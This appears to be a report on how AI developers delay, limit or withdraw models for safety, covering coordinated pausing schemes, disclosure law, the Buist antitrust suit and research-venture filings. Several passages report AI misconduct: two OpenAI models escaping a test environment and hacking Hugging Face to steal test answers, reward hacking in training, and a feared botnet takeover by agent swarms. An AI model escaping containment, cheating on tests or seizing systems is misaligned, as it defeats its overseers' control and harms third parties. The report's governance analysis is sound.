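# Secrecy and public accountability when AI developers hold back models for safety

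## Holding back an AI model for safety, and who can be told

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, sometimes build or begin building a model, then delay, limit or withdraw its release because they think it is dangerous. A decision of this kind is a deployment restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, each made several in 2026. Outsiders know about these decisions mostly because the companies chose to describe them, in some cases months later. It remains an open question whether a developer should have to tell anyone and, if so, whether that should be a regulator in confidence, legislators, outside researchers, investors or everybody.

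### The forms a restraint can take

The simplest way to hold back a working model is to delay its release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was.

A limited release gives only some users access, or gives most users a weakened version. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how Anthropic did both in June 2026 with a single underlying model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted. The public got Claude Fable 5, the same model with classifiers (programs that screen requests) that diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. In September, OpenAI planned a similar split for its model Astra, and Fortune (2026) reported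 that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work on repairing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

In a withdrawal, the developer ends access to a model that people are already using. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone on June 12, 2026, three days after the public release, and restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

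A pause in development comes before there is a model to release, and it delays the release. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the stated purposes were to tighten security around the model's weights (the learned settings that a thief would need to copy) and to improve its alignment (how well it follows its users' intentions and human values).

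Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two much smaller pauses from earlier that year. In February the company threw away three days of training after the model showed signs of reward hacking, which is earning a reward in training without doing the assigned task. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems. Anthropic published this account on August 31 and, as Perez points out, had disclosed neither episode when it happened. Such pauses are the hardest for an outsider to detect because no product is visibly missing.

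### Who makes the decision

All the examples so far were a company's own choice, except the June withdrawal. In that case, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic, unable to sort its users by nationality, withdrew the models for everyone. The directive is unpublished. Some cases are harder to classify as voluntary or ordered. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that same month at the government's request, under protest, although the government's leverage rested only on voluntary agreements.

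Two or more competing developers can also adopt a coordinated delay, in which they hold back by agreement or in response to one another. Anthropic makes the same distinction between pacing within a company and pacing across the field. It thinks pacing across the field requires government and industry to work together in a way that others can verify.

The argument for coordination is that a developer pausing alone may do little except change who is in front. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, illustrates this with a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all developers to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow. If that is right, part of the remedy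 is to give developers a way to learn whether their rivals have stopped.

### The coordinated pausing scheme

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out such a channel in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Their scheme, as Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarises it, has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further training of that model. It also pauses the development and deployment of similar models and publishes no related research.
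3. Other developers receive notice that someone has discovered a model with dangerous capabilities. They too pause work on similar models, stop deploying them and publish no related research.
4. During the pause, investigators analyse the capabilities and the developers put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The third step requires more than a bare alert. Suppose one company finds that its model can break into well-defended networks unaided. A second company cannot tell which of its own models are "similar" enough to pause unless the notice describes either the first model or its capability. Yet the same scheme forbids both companies to publish related research, so they would share information with each other but not through ordinary scientific publication. The five steps also do not specify whether the public is told that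 a pause has begun.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what binds the developers and who discloses a failed test. Under voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and no law compels them, though they would face public pressure to pause. This version needs publicity, because people cannot press a company over a test result they have never heard of. Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract with one another: each commissions a third party to run the tests, notifies the others of a failure, and pauses until the agreed thresholds are met. With a mutual auditor, each developer instead signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who tests all their models and tells the other developers when one fails. The auditor could in principle report the failure without naming the company, which is difficult when developers notify each other directly. In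 the last version, a law or regulation requires the pause. Felstead judges the legal risk under competition law to be slight for voluntary pausing, considerable for a pausing agreement, somewhere in between for a mutual auditor, and absent for a legal mandate.

### What a delay notice could contain

In this report, a delay notice is a document in which a developer tells an authority or other developers that it is holding back a model for safety, why, and for how long. The term has no legal standing. Anthropic, as quoted by Felstead, has argued that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A useful notice would cover at least the first two. The table lists seven items a notice could include. Its entries on need and misuse are judgments about incentives, and any of them could be wrong in a particular case.

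| Item | Who needs it | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| That a restraint exists | Regulators; customers and investors who planned around the release | Rivals who see a chance to get ahead; traders with early word |
| The parties | Competition authorities, which must tell a safety measure from a cartel | Rivals outside the arrangement, who could court the parties' customers |
| The model | Customers; developers judging whether their own models are similar | Thieves deciding whose weights to steal |
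| The trigger, such as a failed test | Developers who may have the same problem; regulators | Attackers, who learn which capability is within reach |
| The evidence | Regulators and researchers checking the claim | Attackers, if it includes working exploits; rivals copying methods |
| The duration | Customers, investors and any developer pausing in response | Rivals timing a launch |
| The conditions for lifting it | Anyone judging whether the developer resumed too soon | A developer that words them loosely enough to resume at will |

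Two announcements from 2026 come close to being public delay notices. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) named the model, Astra, and explained what had triggered the restraint. Based on internal test results from the previous few days and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's own safety policy. OpenAI said it published the announcement to be transparent with the public and the security community. It stopped internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued, as Perez notes. Because this restraint was narrower than the word "pause" might suggest, a reader told only that it existed would have misjudged its extent.

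Anthropic's announcement of November 30 was more informative about the length of the delay and reported no triggering event. Amodei said the company was acting to hold itself to a higher standard, not because of a specific incident or concern (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said the delay could grow longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Taken alone, that condition gives an outsider nothing to check in January, because it depends on whether the company itself is satisfied.

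The industry's standing policies are loose in the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. The median score was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and left unclear who had the final decision. A delay notice that only cited such a policy would be as vague as the policy itself.

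### Whether any law requires one

No AI law in force appears to require a delay notice. The best evidence is Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Perez was looking for duties to stop AI systems, found binding ones in only seven instruments, and does not claim to have covered everything, so the survey supports the conclusion but does not prove it.

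California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose current text takes effect on January 1, 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to elicit it. A developer that catches its model doing this in such a test and withholds the model therefore does not have to report it under that clause.

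In the European Union, the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The EU's voluntary code of practice also commits its signatories to hold back a model whose risks they themselves find unacceptable. The closest things to a duty of notice are in the EU AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems and in Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026. Under the EU rules, an organisation that suspends its use of such a system because of a danger must inform the supplier and the authorities, and a supplier that takes corrective action must inform those who distribute and use the system. Vietnam's law requires developers to notify the authorities when a serious incident occurs. These duties apply only once a system is in circulation or an incident has occurred. A developer whose model fails a test and stays in the laboratory would ordinarily not have to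 notify anyone under these rules, though a report filed for another purpose might mention the delay.

### The possible readers

A regulator is the obvious first reader, since it may have the power to demand evidence or forbid a release. Legislators need less detail about any one model and more about how often companies hold models back, why, and for how long. They also have proposals to weigh, such as the law outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which would cover risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. Outside researchers can assess whether the evidence justifies holding a model back, or holding it back for longer.

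Stelling and colleagues observe that customers who build products on a model take on some of its operational and legal risks, and that investors want to know their exposure. The news can also move share prices. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the November announcement, so anyone who knew a day earlier could have profited by trading on it. The public has a different claim to be told, because it would bear much of the harm from a dangerous release without being party to any contract.

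Rival developers already have something like a private channel. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but Felstead found very few public details of how it works. Foreign states are the only group that nobody proposes to notify. They will read anything made public and may steal information that is kept secret.

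What a developer tells a US regulator can later become public under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The 1966 law lets anyone, citizen or not, request a federal agency's records without giving a reason, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The exemptions most relevant to a delay notice protect classified national-security information, material that another statute makes secret, and trade secrets and confidential commercial information. An official's promise to keep a notice secret therefore depends on whether an exemption covers it. An agency that withholds part of a record must normally release the rest, and a requester who disagrees with what was withheld can sue. FOIA does not cover Congress, the courts, state governments (which have their own disclosure laws) or private companies.

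### Confidentiality and publicity

One argument for keeping a notice confidential is that the trigger and the evidence, which other developers and regulators most need, would also be the most useful details to an attacker. Even a summary can show that a certain kind of attack is now possible and worth attempting. Another argument is that confidentiality encourages candour. A company that expects its notice to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit will have its lawyers write it, and may not send one if the law doesn't require it. A confidential submission, which a public body legally promises not to release, lets a regulator see test results while they are still uncertain. It also avoids giving rivals a timetable for overtaking the developer, which would otherwise be a reason not to hold the model back.

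The case for publicity starts with the decision-makers' own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A company in that position may have both sound safety reasons and commercial reasons for a delay, and outsiders can separate them only if they can see what triggered the delay and what its terms are. Secrecy makes government decisions hard to judge too. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable capabilities. People who could see neither side's evidence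 could not tell which was right.

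## The September 2026 slowdown proposal and the lawsuit built on public statements

Between June and September 2026, leaders of several frontier developers discussed slowing down together, much of it in public. On September 18, six days after the best-known of these statements, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), accusing them of making an illegal agreement and using the executives' public statements as the evidence. If the suit succeeds on that evidence, American antitrust law will give developers a reason to say less about their restraints.

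### Three months of public statements

In June the Anthropic Institute, an arm of the company, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without human help. The Institute wrote that nobody had reached this point but that AI was speeding up AI development at an alarming pace, and it thought the world should have the option of slowing or pausing. As Felstead quotes the essay, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

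The conditions required several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop on the same terms, and each had to be able to check that the others had stopped. The Institute also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Safety aside, a company was announcing that it would restrict its output if its competitors restricted theirs.

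On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signatories said the world lacked the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the many signatories he had talked to wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause now.

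The statement followed a security breach that had alarmed the industry. Two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped an internal test environment and reached the open internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model and cut off its researchers' access to it.

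Shortly before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*). OpenAI had also recently delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

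Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on September 12, gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, he feared that more capable models might repeat the Hugging Face attack. He thought that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one would behave. He now believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

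His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
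3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. He acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wrote that the government could mediate, or it could stay out of the discussions and "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes this passage, which later became central to the lawsuit.

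Three rivals publicly endorsed the proposal on the same day: OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Google DeepMind co-founder and chair Demis Hassabis, and Musk, who posted "Dario is right". On September 14 Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed a day later that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

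### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

The Sherman Act has been the main US antitrust statute since 1890. Its first section prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", so a violation requires an agreement. A company that decides alone to withhold a product does not break section 1. Neither do two developers that each hold back after reading of the other's delay, if there is no understanding between them. They may break it if they promise each other to hold back. The agreement does not have to be signed, since courts can infer one from what companies say and do.

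Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, or in themselves. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the defendants cannot justify it. For example, four bakeries that agree to bake less bread have broken the law even if people in the town would be healthier eating less of it.

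In a coordinated pause, rivals would promise one another to hold back their products. Felstead thinks a court might condemn this per se because it looks like a limit on output. He cites NCAA v. Board of Regents, a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court said that courts "ordinarily" condemn output limits this way. The Court made an exception in that case because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some restraints, and it struck down the television plan under the rule of reason instead. Developers could ask for the same treatment, but their argument would be weaker, since AI models can exist without a joint pause.

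The rule of reason would not necessarily protect them either. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineering association defended a rule in its ethics code that barred members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and that an industry could not escape the statute by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its field. The engineers' losing argument is very close to the argument for pacing AI, which is that developers racing each other will cut corners and people will get hurt.

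Felstead sees some room to treat frontier AI differently because its risks are catastrophic, widely spread, and borne largely by people who are not party to any transaction. The last point distinguishes AI less than it seems to, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. The scale of the possible harm is a real difference, but the reasoning in Professional Engineers did not depend on how many people bad engineering might kill.

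These rules explain how Felstead ranks the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed:

- Voluntary pausing raises little concern because nobody has agreed to anything.
- A pausing agreement carries the most risk. The parties commit themselves to curtail supply, and a court could condemn that without hearing their reasons.
- A mutual auditor is easier to defend, since each developer contracts only with the auditor. Even so, one company's failed test halts another company's product, much as a direct agreement would.
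- A statute that ordered developers to stop at a set threshold would largely remove the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

In the second and third versions, the features that make a pause work also help to prove that it exists. Before stopping, a sensible developer would want commitments from its rivals, notice of their failed tests, a way to verify that they had stopped and some penalty for cheating. A plaintiff would want to show a jury the same things, so a delay notice that one developer sends to another as a safety measure could also be used as evidence at trial.

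A company's lawyers could advise against all this even without expecting to lose. Felstead points to years of litigation, treble damages (three times the proven loss), follow-on class actions, and state attorneys general, who can sue even when federal officials choose not to.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The four named plaintiffs in Buist v. Anthropic PBC pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent every other paid subscriber in the country. They filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They claim that the four defendants, which are direct competitors, agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

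Stan found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in the complaint. Every factual source is a press report or a named executive's public statement. The plaintiffs present this as a strength, writing that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' replies were the acceptance. They also point out that no waiver exists and that Congress has enacted no exemption. They treat Amodei's mention of a waiver as proof that the companies understood their conduct as coordination, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent.

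The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They hardly need to, because under Professional Engineers sincerity would not be a defence. They do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Because section 1 covers only agreements, under their legal theory each company may still slow down by itself, as OpenAI did with Astra.

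Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, described the case differently, telling the Associated Press that AI could "kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies controlled AI safety. This fits poorly with a claim that subscribers are losing out on faster progress. It is closer to an argument about accountability, and a version of it would apply to any pause companies arranged among themselves.

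The plaintiffs will probably find the agreement hardest to prove. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that an antitrust complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just that companies behaved alike. Musk's "Dario is right" endorses an opinion but does not commit SpaceXAI to any date, model or rate of progress. Altman's remark is ambiguous, since "providing this confidence" could mean demonstrating that OpenAI's models are safe without slowing down. Amodei was proposing something he thought partly impossible without government help.

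Lehane's confirmation is better evidence because it concerns actual contact between companies. But it covers only three of the four defendants, and companies can work together on safety without agreeing to go slower. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show a loss. According to Fortune, they argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of subscriptions. A court can issue an injunction against a threatened harm, but it awards damages only for harm that has already happened.

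Other details favour the plaintiffs. Gibson describes Amodei as writing in a personal capacity, which might have separated the essay from the company, but Amodei also used it to commit Anthropic to embedded evaluators. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that companies would not lose ground by being careful, but an antitrust lawyer could read the phrase as describing an agreement between rivals not to compete on speed.

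As of September 19, the day after the filing, none of the four companies had responded to the Associated Press's request for comment. The court had issued no rulings, and the class was only proposed. In a suit of this kind, the first substantial ruling usually comes on a motion to dismiss, in which the defendants argue that the complaint would fail even if every factual claim in it were true.

### Whether the law rewards secrecy

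Buist shows that open talk about restraint creates legal evidence. If the executives had said nothing in public that September, these plaintiffs would have had almost nothing to file. Amodei's candour about the legal problem made matters worse for his company, and a lawyer who has read the complaint will tell the next chief executive not to mention a waiver. One could conclude that the law therefore rewards companies for keeping quiet.

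The second part is weaker. A complaint is only an accusation, and if the judge dismisses this one for lack of an agreement, executives will learn that they can debate a slowdown in public without liability. Private arrangements also leave evidence. Once a suit survives a motion to dismiss, plaintiffs can demand emails and question executives under oath, and a disaffected employee may go public long before that. Secrecy therefore mostly delays disclosure, and it makes the companies look worse when the arrangement is revealed.

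The suit more plausibly encourages companies to leave rivals out of their announcements than to stay silent. Anthropic publicly announced its training delay ten weeks after the filing. It attached a vague condition, that it be satisfied with its own progress by January. A cautious antitrust lawyer would want that wording because it describes a decision the company makes alone. A more informative condition, such as a safety threshold shared by several developers and a promise to wait until all of them had met it, would look much more like an agreement. Legal advice may not have influenced the wording, but antitrust law here discourages the details the public would need to check the announcement.

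Section 1 does not distinguish between open and secret agreements, despite a common belief that openness should count in the companies' favour. The engineers put their ban in a code of ethics and the NCAA ran its television plan publicly, and both lost. Secrecy matters mainly as evidence, because judges and juries readily infer a guilty purpose from hidden meetings. Concealment can also give victims more time to sue.

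Openness still had practical value for the customers, though not for the companies. Subscribers who disliked the proposal could read it and challenge it in court within a week. They could not have done that with the private work that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been doing for several weeks before Lehane mentioned it. When he confirmed the work, he told the public little more than that it was happening.

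These points favour sending a delay notice to a public body rather than a competitor. A developer that tells a regulator about a delay has not made an agreement with a rival, and even the Buist plaintiffs accept that companies may take their concerns to the government. Publishing the notice is also fairly safe, provided the developer does not make its restraint conditional on what other developers do. The legal risk rises when the notice goes to another developer that has promised to act on it.

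### The fight over an exemption

An exemption would let rivals discuss a delay without making these calculations. Amodei had suggested a narrow exemption for certain safety conversations, but many people in Washington responded as if he had asked for permission to form a cartel.

*Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reproduces Politico's report of a Senate hearing on September 15. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, accused AI executives of trying to lock in a monopoly and said that anyone about to destroy the world should simply stop. Josh Hawley, also a Republican, said he would never agree to exemptions that let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together". Other senators, however, had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust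 exemption to defense bill*).

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. The two requests are compatible if a company expects legislation to take years, but Ferguson had a point, because a binding law would make most of the antitrust exemption unnecessary.

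The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted a barrier against competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as asking both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. The charge fits the slowdown itself less well, because if only the leaders slow down, the companies behind them gain ground, as the Anthropic Institute had warned. The common safety standards in Amodei's plan are more open to suspicion, because the largest companies would help to write them and could most easily afford to comply.

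Other critics agreed that safety talks should happen but disputed the need for a new law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption request a ruse and proposed their own structure for the talks in the meantime. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, responded similarly from the business side in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. He argued that several existing routes, with varying degrees of protection and oversight, leave developers more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

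Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took a position close to Miller's. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked its panel in November whether competitors who agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities need special protection. Because the Chamber chose the panel, the answers are a better guide to the arguments than to professional opinion.

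The most common view was that Congress should not create an exemption but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Some respondents suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One of them added that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Two others wanted no special treatment. One preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they would not put safety first unprompted. The other thought a standard-setting body could handle the problem under existing law.

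A more technical disagreement concerned what the agencies should consider. One expert objected to any approach that invited officials to weigh safety benefits against lost competition. This respondent wrote that the Professional Engineers decision arguably forbids such balancing, and that once safety counts as an excuse, other social goals will follow. The same person still favoured guidance, which is easier to withdraw than a statute. Only one respondent in the published answers was open to a formal exemption, and that respondent thought explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would start a "slippery slope".

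Felstead had also asked for guidance, in June, and noted that the Justice Department and the FTC had opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors. He wanted the agencies to explain when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason, but he opposed any general exemption for AI companies. Such guidance would reassure developers about federal enforcement. It would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it could not have prevented four subscribers from filing Buist. Blocking such suits would take an act of Congress, which almost nobody on the Chamber's panel wanted.

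## Competition-law filings that publish the outline and seal the details

Since 1984, Congress has let competing companies that do research together reduce the damages they might owe in private antitrust suits by telling the government about their project. The government publishes a short notice with the companies' names and their general field, and keeps the rest secret. The current version of the law, the U.S. Congress's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, added joint production, and a 2004 amendment added organisations that set technical standards. The Act does not cover an agreement to hold back an AI model, but a delay notice could use the same division between a published outline and a sealed file.

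### How a filing works

If two battery makers sign an agreement to study a new material, the Act calls this a joint venture, a term that covers joint experiments, testing, production and exchanges of research information. The companies do not have to report it. The Act says that "any party to a joint venture, acting on such venture's behalf, may" file a notification, so one company can file for both. A company that files must do so within 90 days of entering into the written agreement, and must send the notification to the Justice Department and the FTC at the same time.

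The notification must disclose "the identities of the parties" and "the nature and objectives of such venture". A production venture must also give the nationality of each party and of whoever controls that party. When a company joins or leaves, the venture must report the change within 90 days to keep its protection.

Within 30 days of receiving the notification, one of the agencies publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice "identifies the parties to such venture" and "describes in general terms the area of planned activity". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, the companies submit the first draft and must approve the final wording. The department's template, *Joint Venture Notice*, has blanks for the parties' names, their home cities and their general area of activity, but none for the project's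 purpose or length. A reader could learn that the two battery makers are researching materials together, but not which material or why.

The rest of the submission "shall be exempt from disclosure" under FOIA, the public-records law, and "shall not be made publicly available". The same protection covers anything the agencies learn if they investigate the venture. The exemption is much firmer than an official's promise of secrecy because it is written into the Act. Courts and administrative tribunals can still use the file under a protective order, which restricts who may read it.

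Companies can withdraw the notification before the notice appears. They then get no protection and the public learns nothing, although officials have already read the file. According to the U.S. Code (2011), Congress also provided in 1993 for reports listing a year's ventures by purpose and party. The reports were to include any antitrust cases the two agencies had brought over notified ventures, which would give readers some idea of whether companies were abusing the system.

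### What the filer gains

Joint ventures get one benefit, review under the rule of reason, without filing anything. A contract to carry out a venture "shall not be deemed illegal per se", and a court must judge it "on the basis of its reasonableness".

Filing limits a successful plaintiff to "the actual damages sustained by such person" instead of three times that amount. If customers proved a loss of $50 million, the companies would owe $50 million plus interest and legal costs, instead of $150 million plus costs. The limit also applies to similar claims under state law. But a court can still find the companies liable and order them to stop.

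Filers have reason to be candid with the government. The limit on damages covers only conduct "within the scope of a notification", so a company risks treble damages for anything it leaves out. The Department of Justice warns filers that their protection depends on "the adequacy of their notification". Filers also have reason to file early, because a plaintiff who sues before the notification takes effect can still claim treble damages.

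None of this encourages companies to be candid with the public. The scope of the protection depends on the sealed notification, so a company loses nothing by making the published notice as vague as the agencies will accept.

The Act also makes the fact that companies filed admissible only to show that they qualify for the lower damages. A plaintiff could not present it as a sign of guilt, the way the plaintiffs in Buist v. Anthropic tried to present the executives' public statements.

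### Why the Act does not cover a pause

Two AI developers could probably use the Act to design and run safety tests together. Felstead thinks it would cover joint red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and exchanges of technical benchmarks. The difficulty begins when a model fails the tests and the developers agree to hold it back.

The definition of a joint venture excludes any agreement "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving the marketing, distribution, or provision" of a party's products, with a few exceptions for what the venture itself produces. This exclusion covers an agreement between two companies not to release their own finished models. Congress also excluded most agreements "to restrict or require participation" by a party in other research and development, which would normally include an agreement to pause training.

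These exclusions leave the legality of a pause to the ordinary antitrust rules, so a court could condemn it per se and award treble damages even if the developers had described it fully to both agencies. The exclusions make sense in a law meant to promote research and trade, because without them a cartel could have called itself a research project, filed a notification and limited its damages.

The Act also protects only companies "making or performing a contract". Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* therefore considers the notification process generally unavailable for work on AI risks. Researchers who find a flaw that affects several companies may need to contact their counterparts quickly, and a formal contract would slow them down. This objection is weaker for a coordinated delay, because companies about to give up weeks of sales have an obvious reason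 to put the terms in writing.

Felstead also suggests that a mutual auditor (one outside body that tests several developers' models) might count as a standards organisation. The Act excludes price-fixing and market division from standards work but does not mention limits on output. However, a standards organisation must have open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process, which would be hard to combine with a confidential alarm about a dangerous model. The Act's definition of a standards organisation also leaves out the companies that take part, so the auditor might be safe in setting the threshold while the developers that stopped because of it remained exposed.

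### Felstead's proposed amendment

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) proposes keeping the Act and adding a narrow exception to its ban on output restrictions. Developers could agree to hold back a model if the restriction was "demonstrably linked to risk mitigation" and adopted through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". Only specific safety triggers would qualify, such as newly discovered vulnerabilities and emerging dangerous capabilities.

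The time limit would make it harder to disguise a permanent cartel as a safety measure, and the trigger requirement would rule out a general agreement to go slower. Dario Amodei's proposal for limits on the overall rate of AI progress would probably not qualify. Felstead offers the amendment as a starting point and leaves open who would review a pause, how long it could last and who could see the process. If the Act's existing filing rules applied, the "transparent" process would be open to two agencies, and everyone else would see only a few lines about it.

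The amendment would protect developers less than it first appears to. Courts would judge pauses under the rule of reason instead of condemning them per se, but under the Act they would consider "all relevant factors affecting competition". The Supreme Court held in the Professional Engineers case that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. A developer might therefore escape automatic condemnation but still be unable to argue that its pause prevented a catastrophe. It could argue that a short pause did little harm to competition, which would be easier to show for 60 days than for a year. The lower damages would be a more dependable benefit. To make safety itself a defence, Congress would have to add it to the factors that courts consider.

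### The exemption senators wanted in the defence bill

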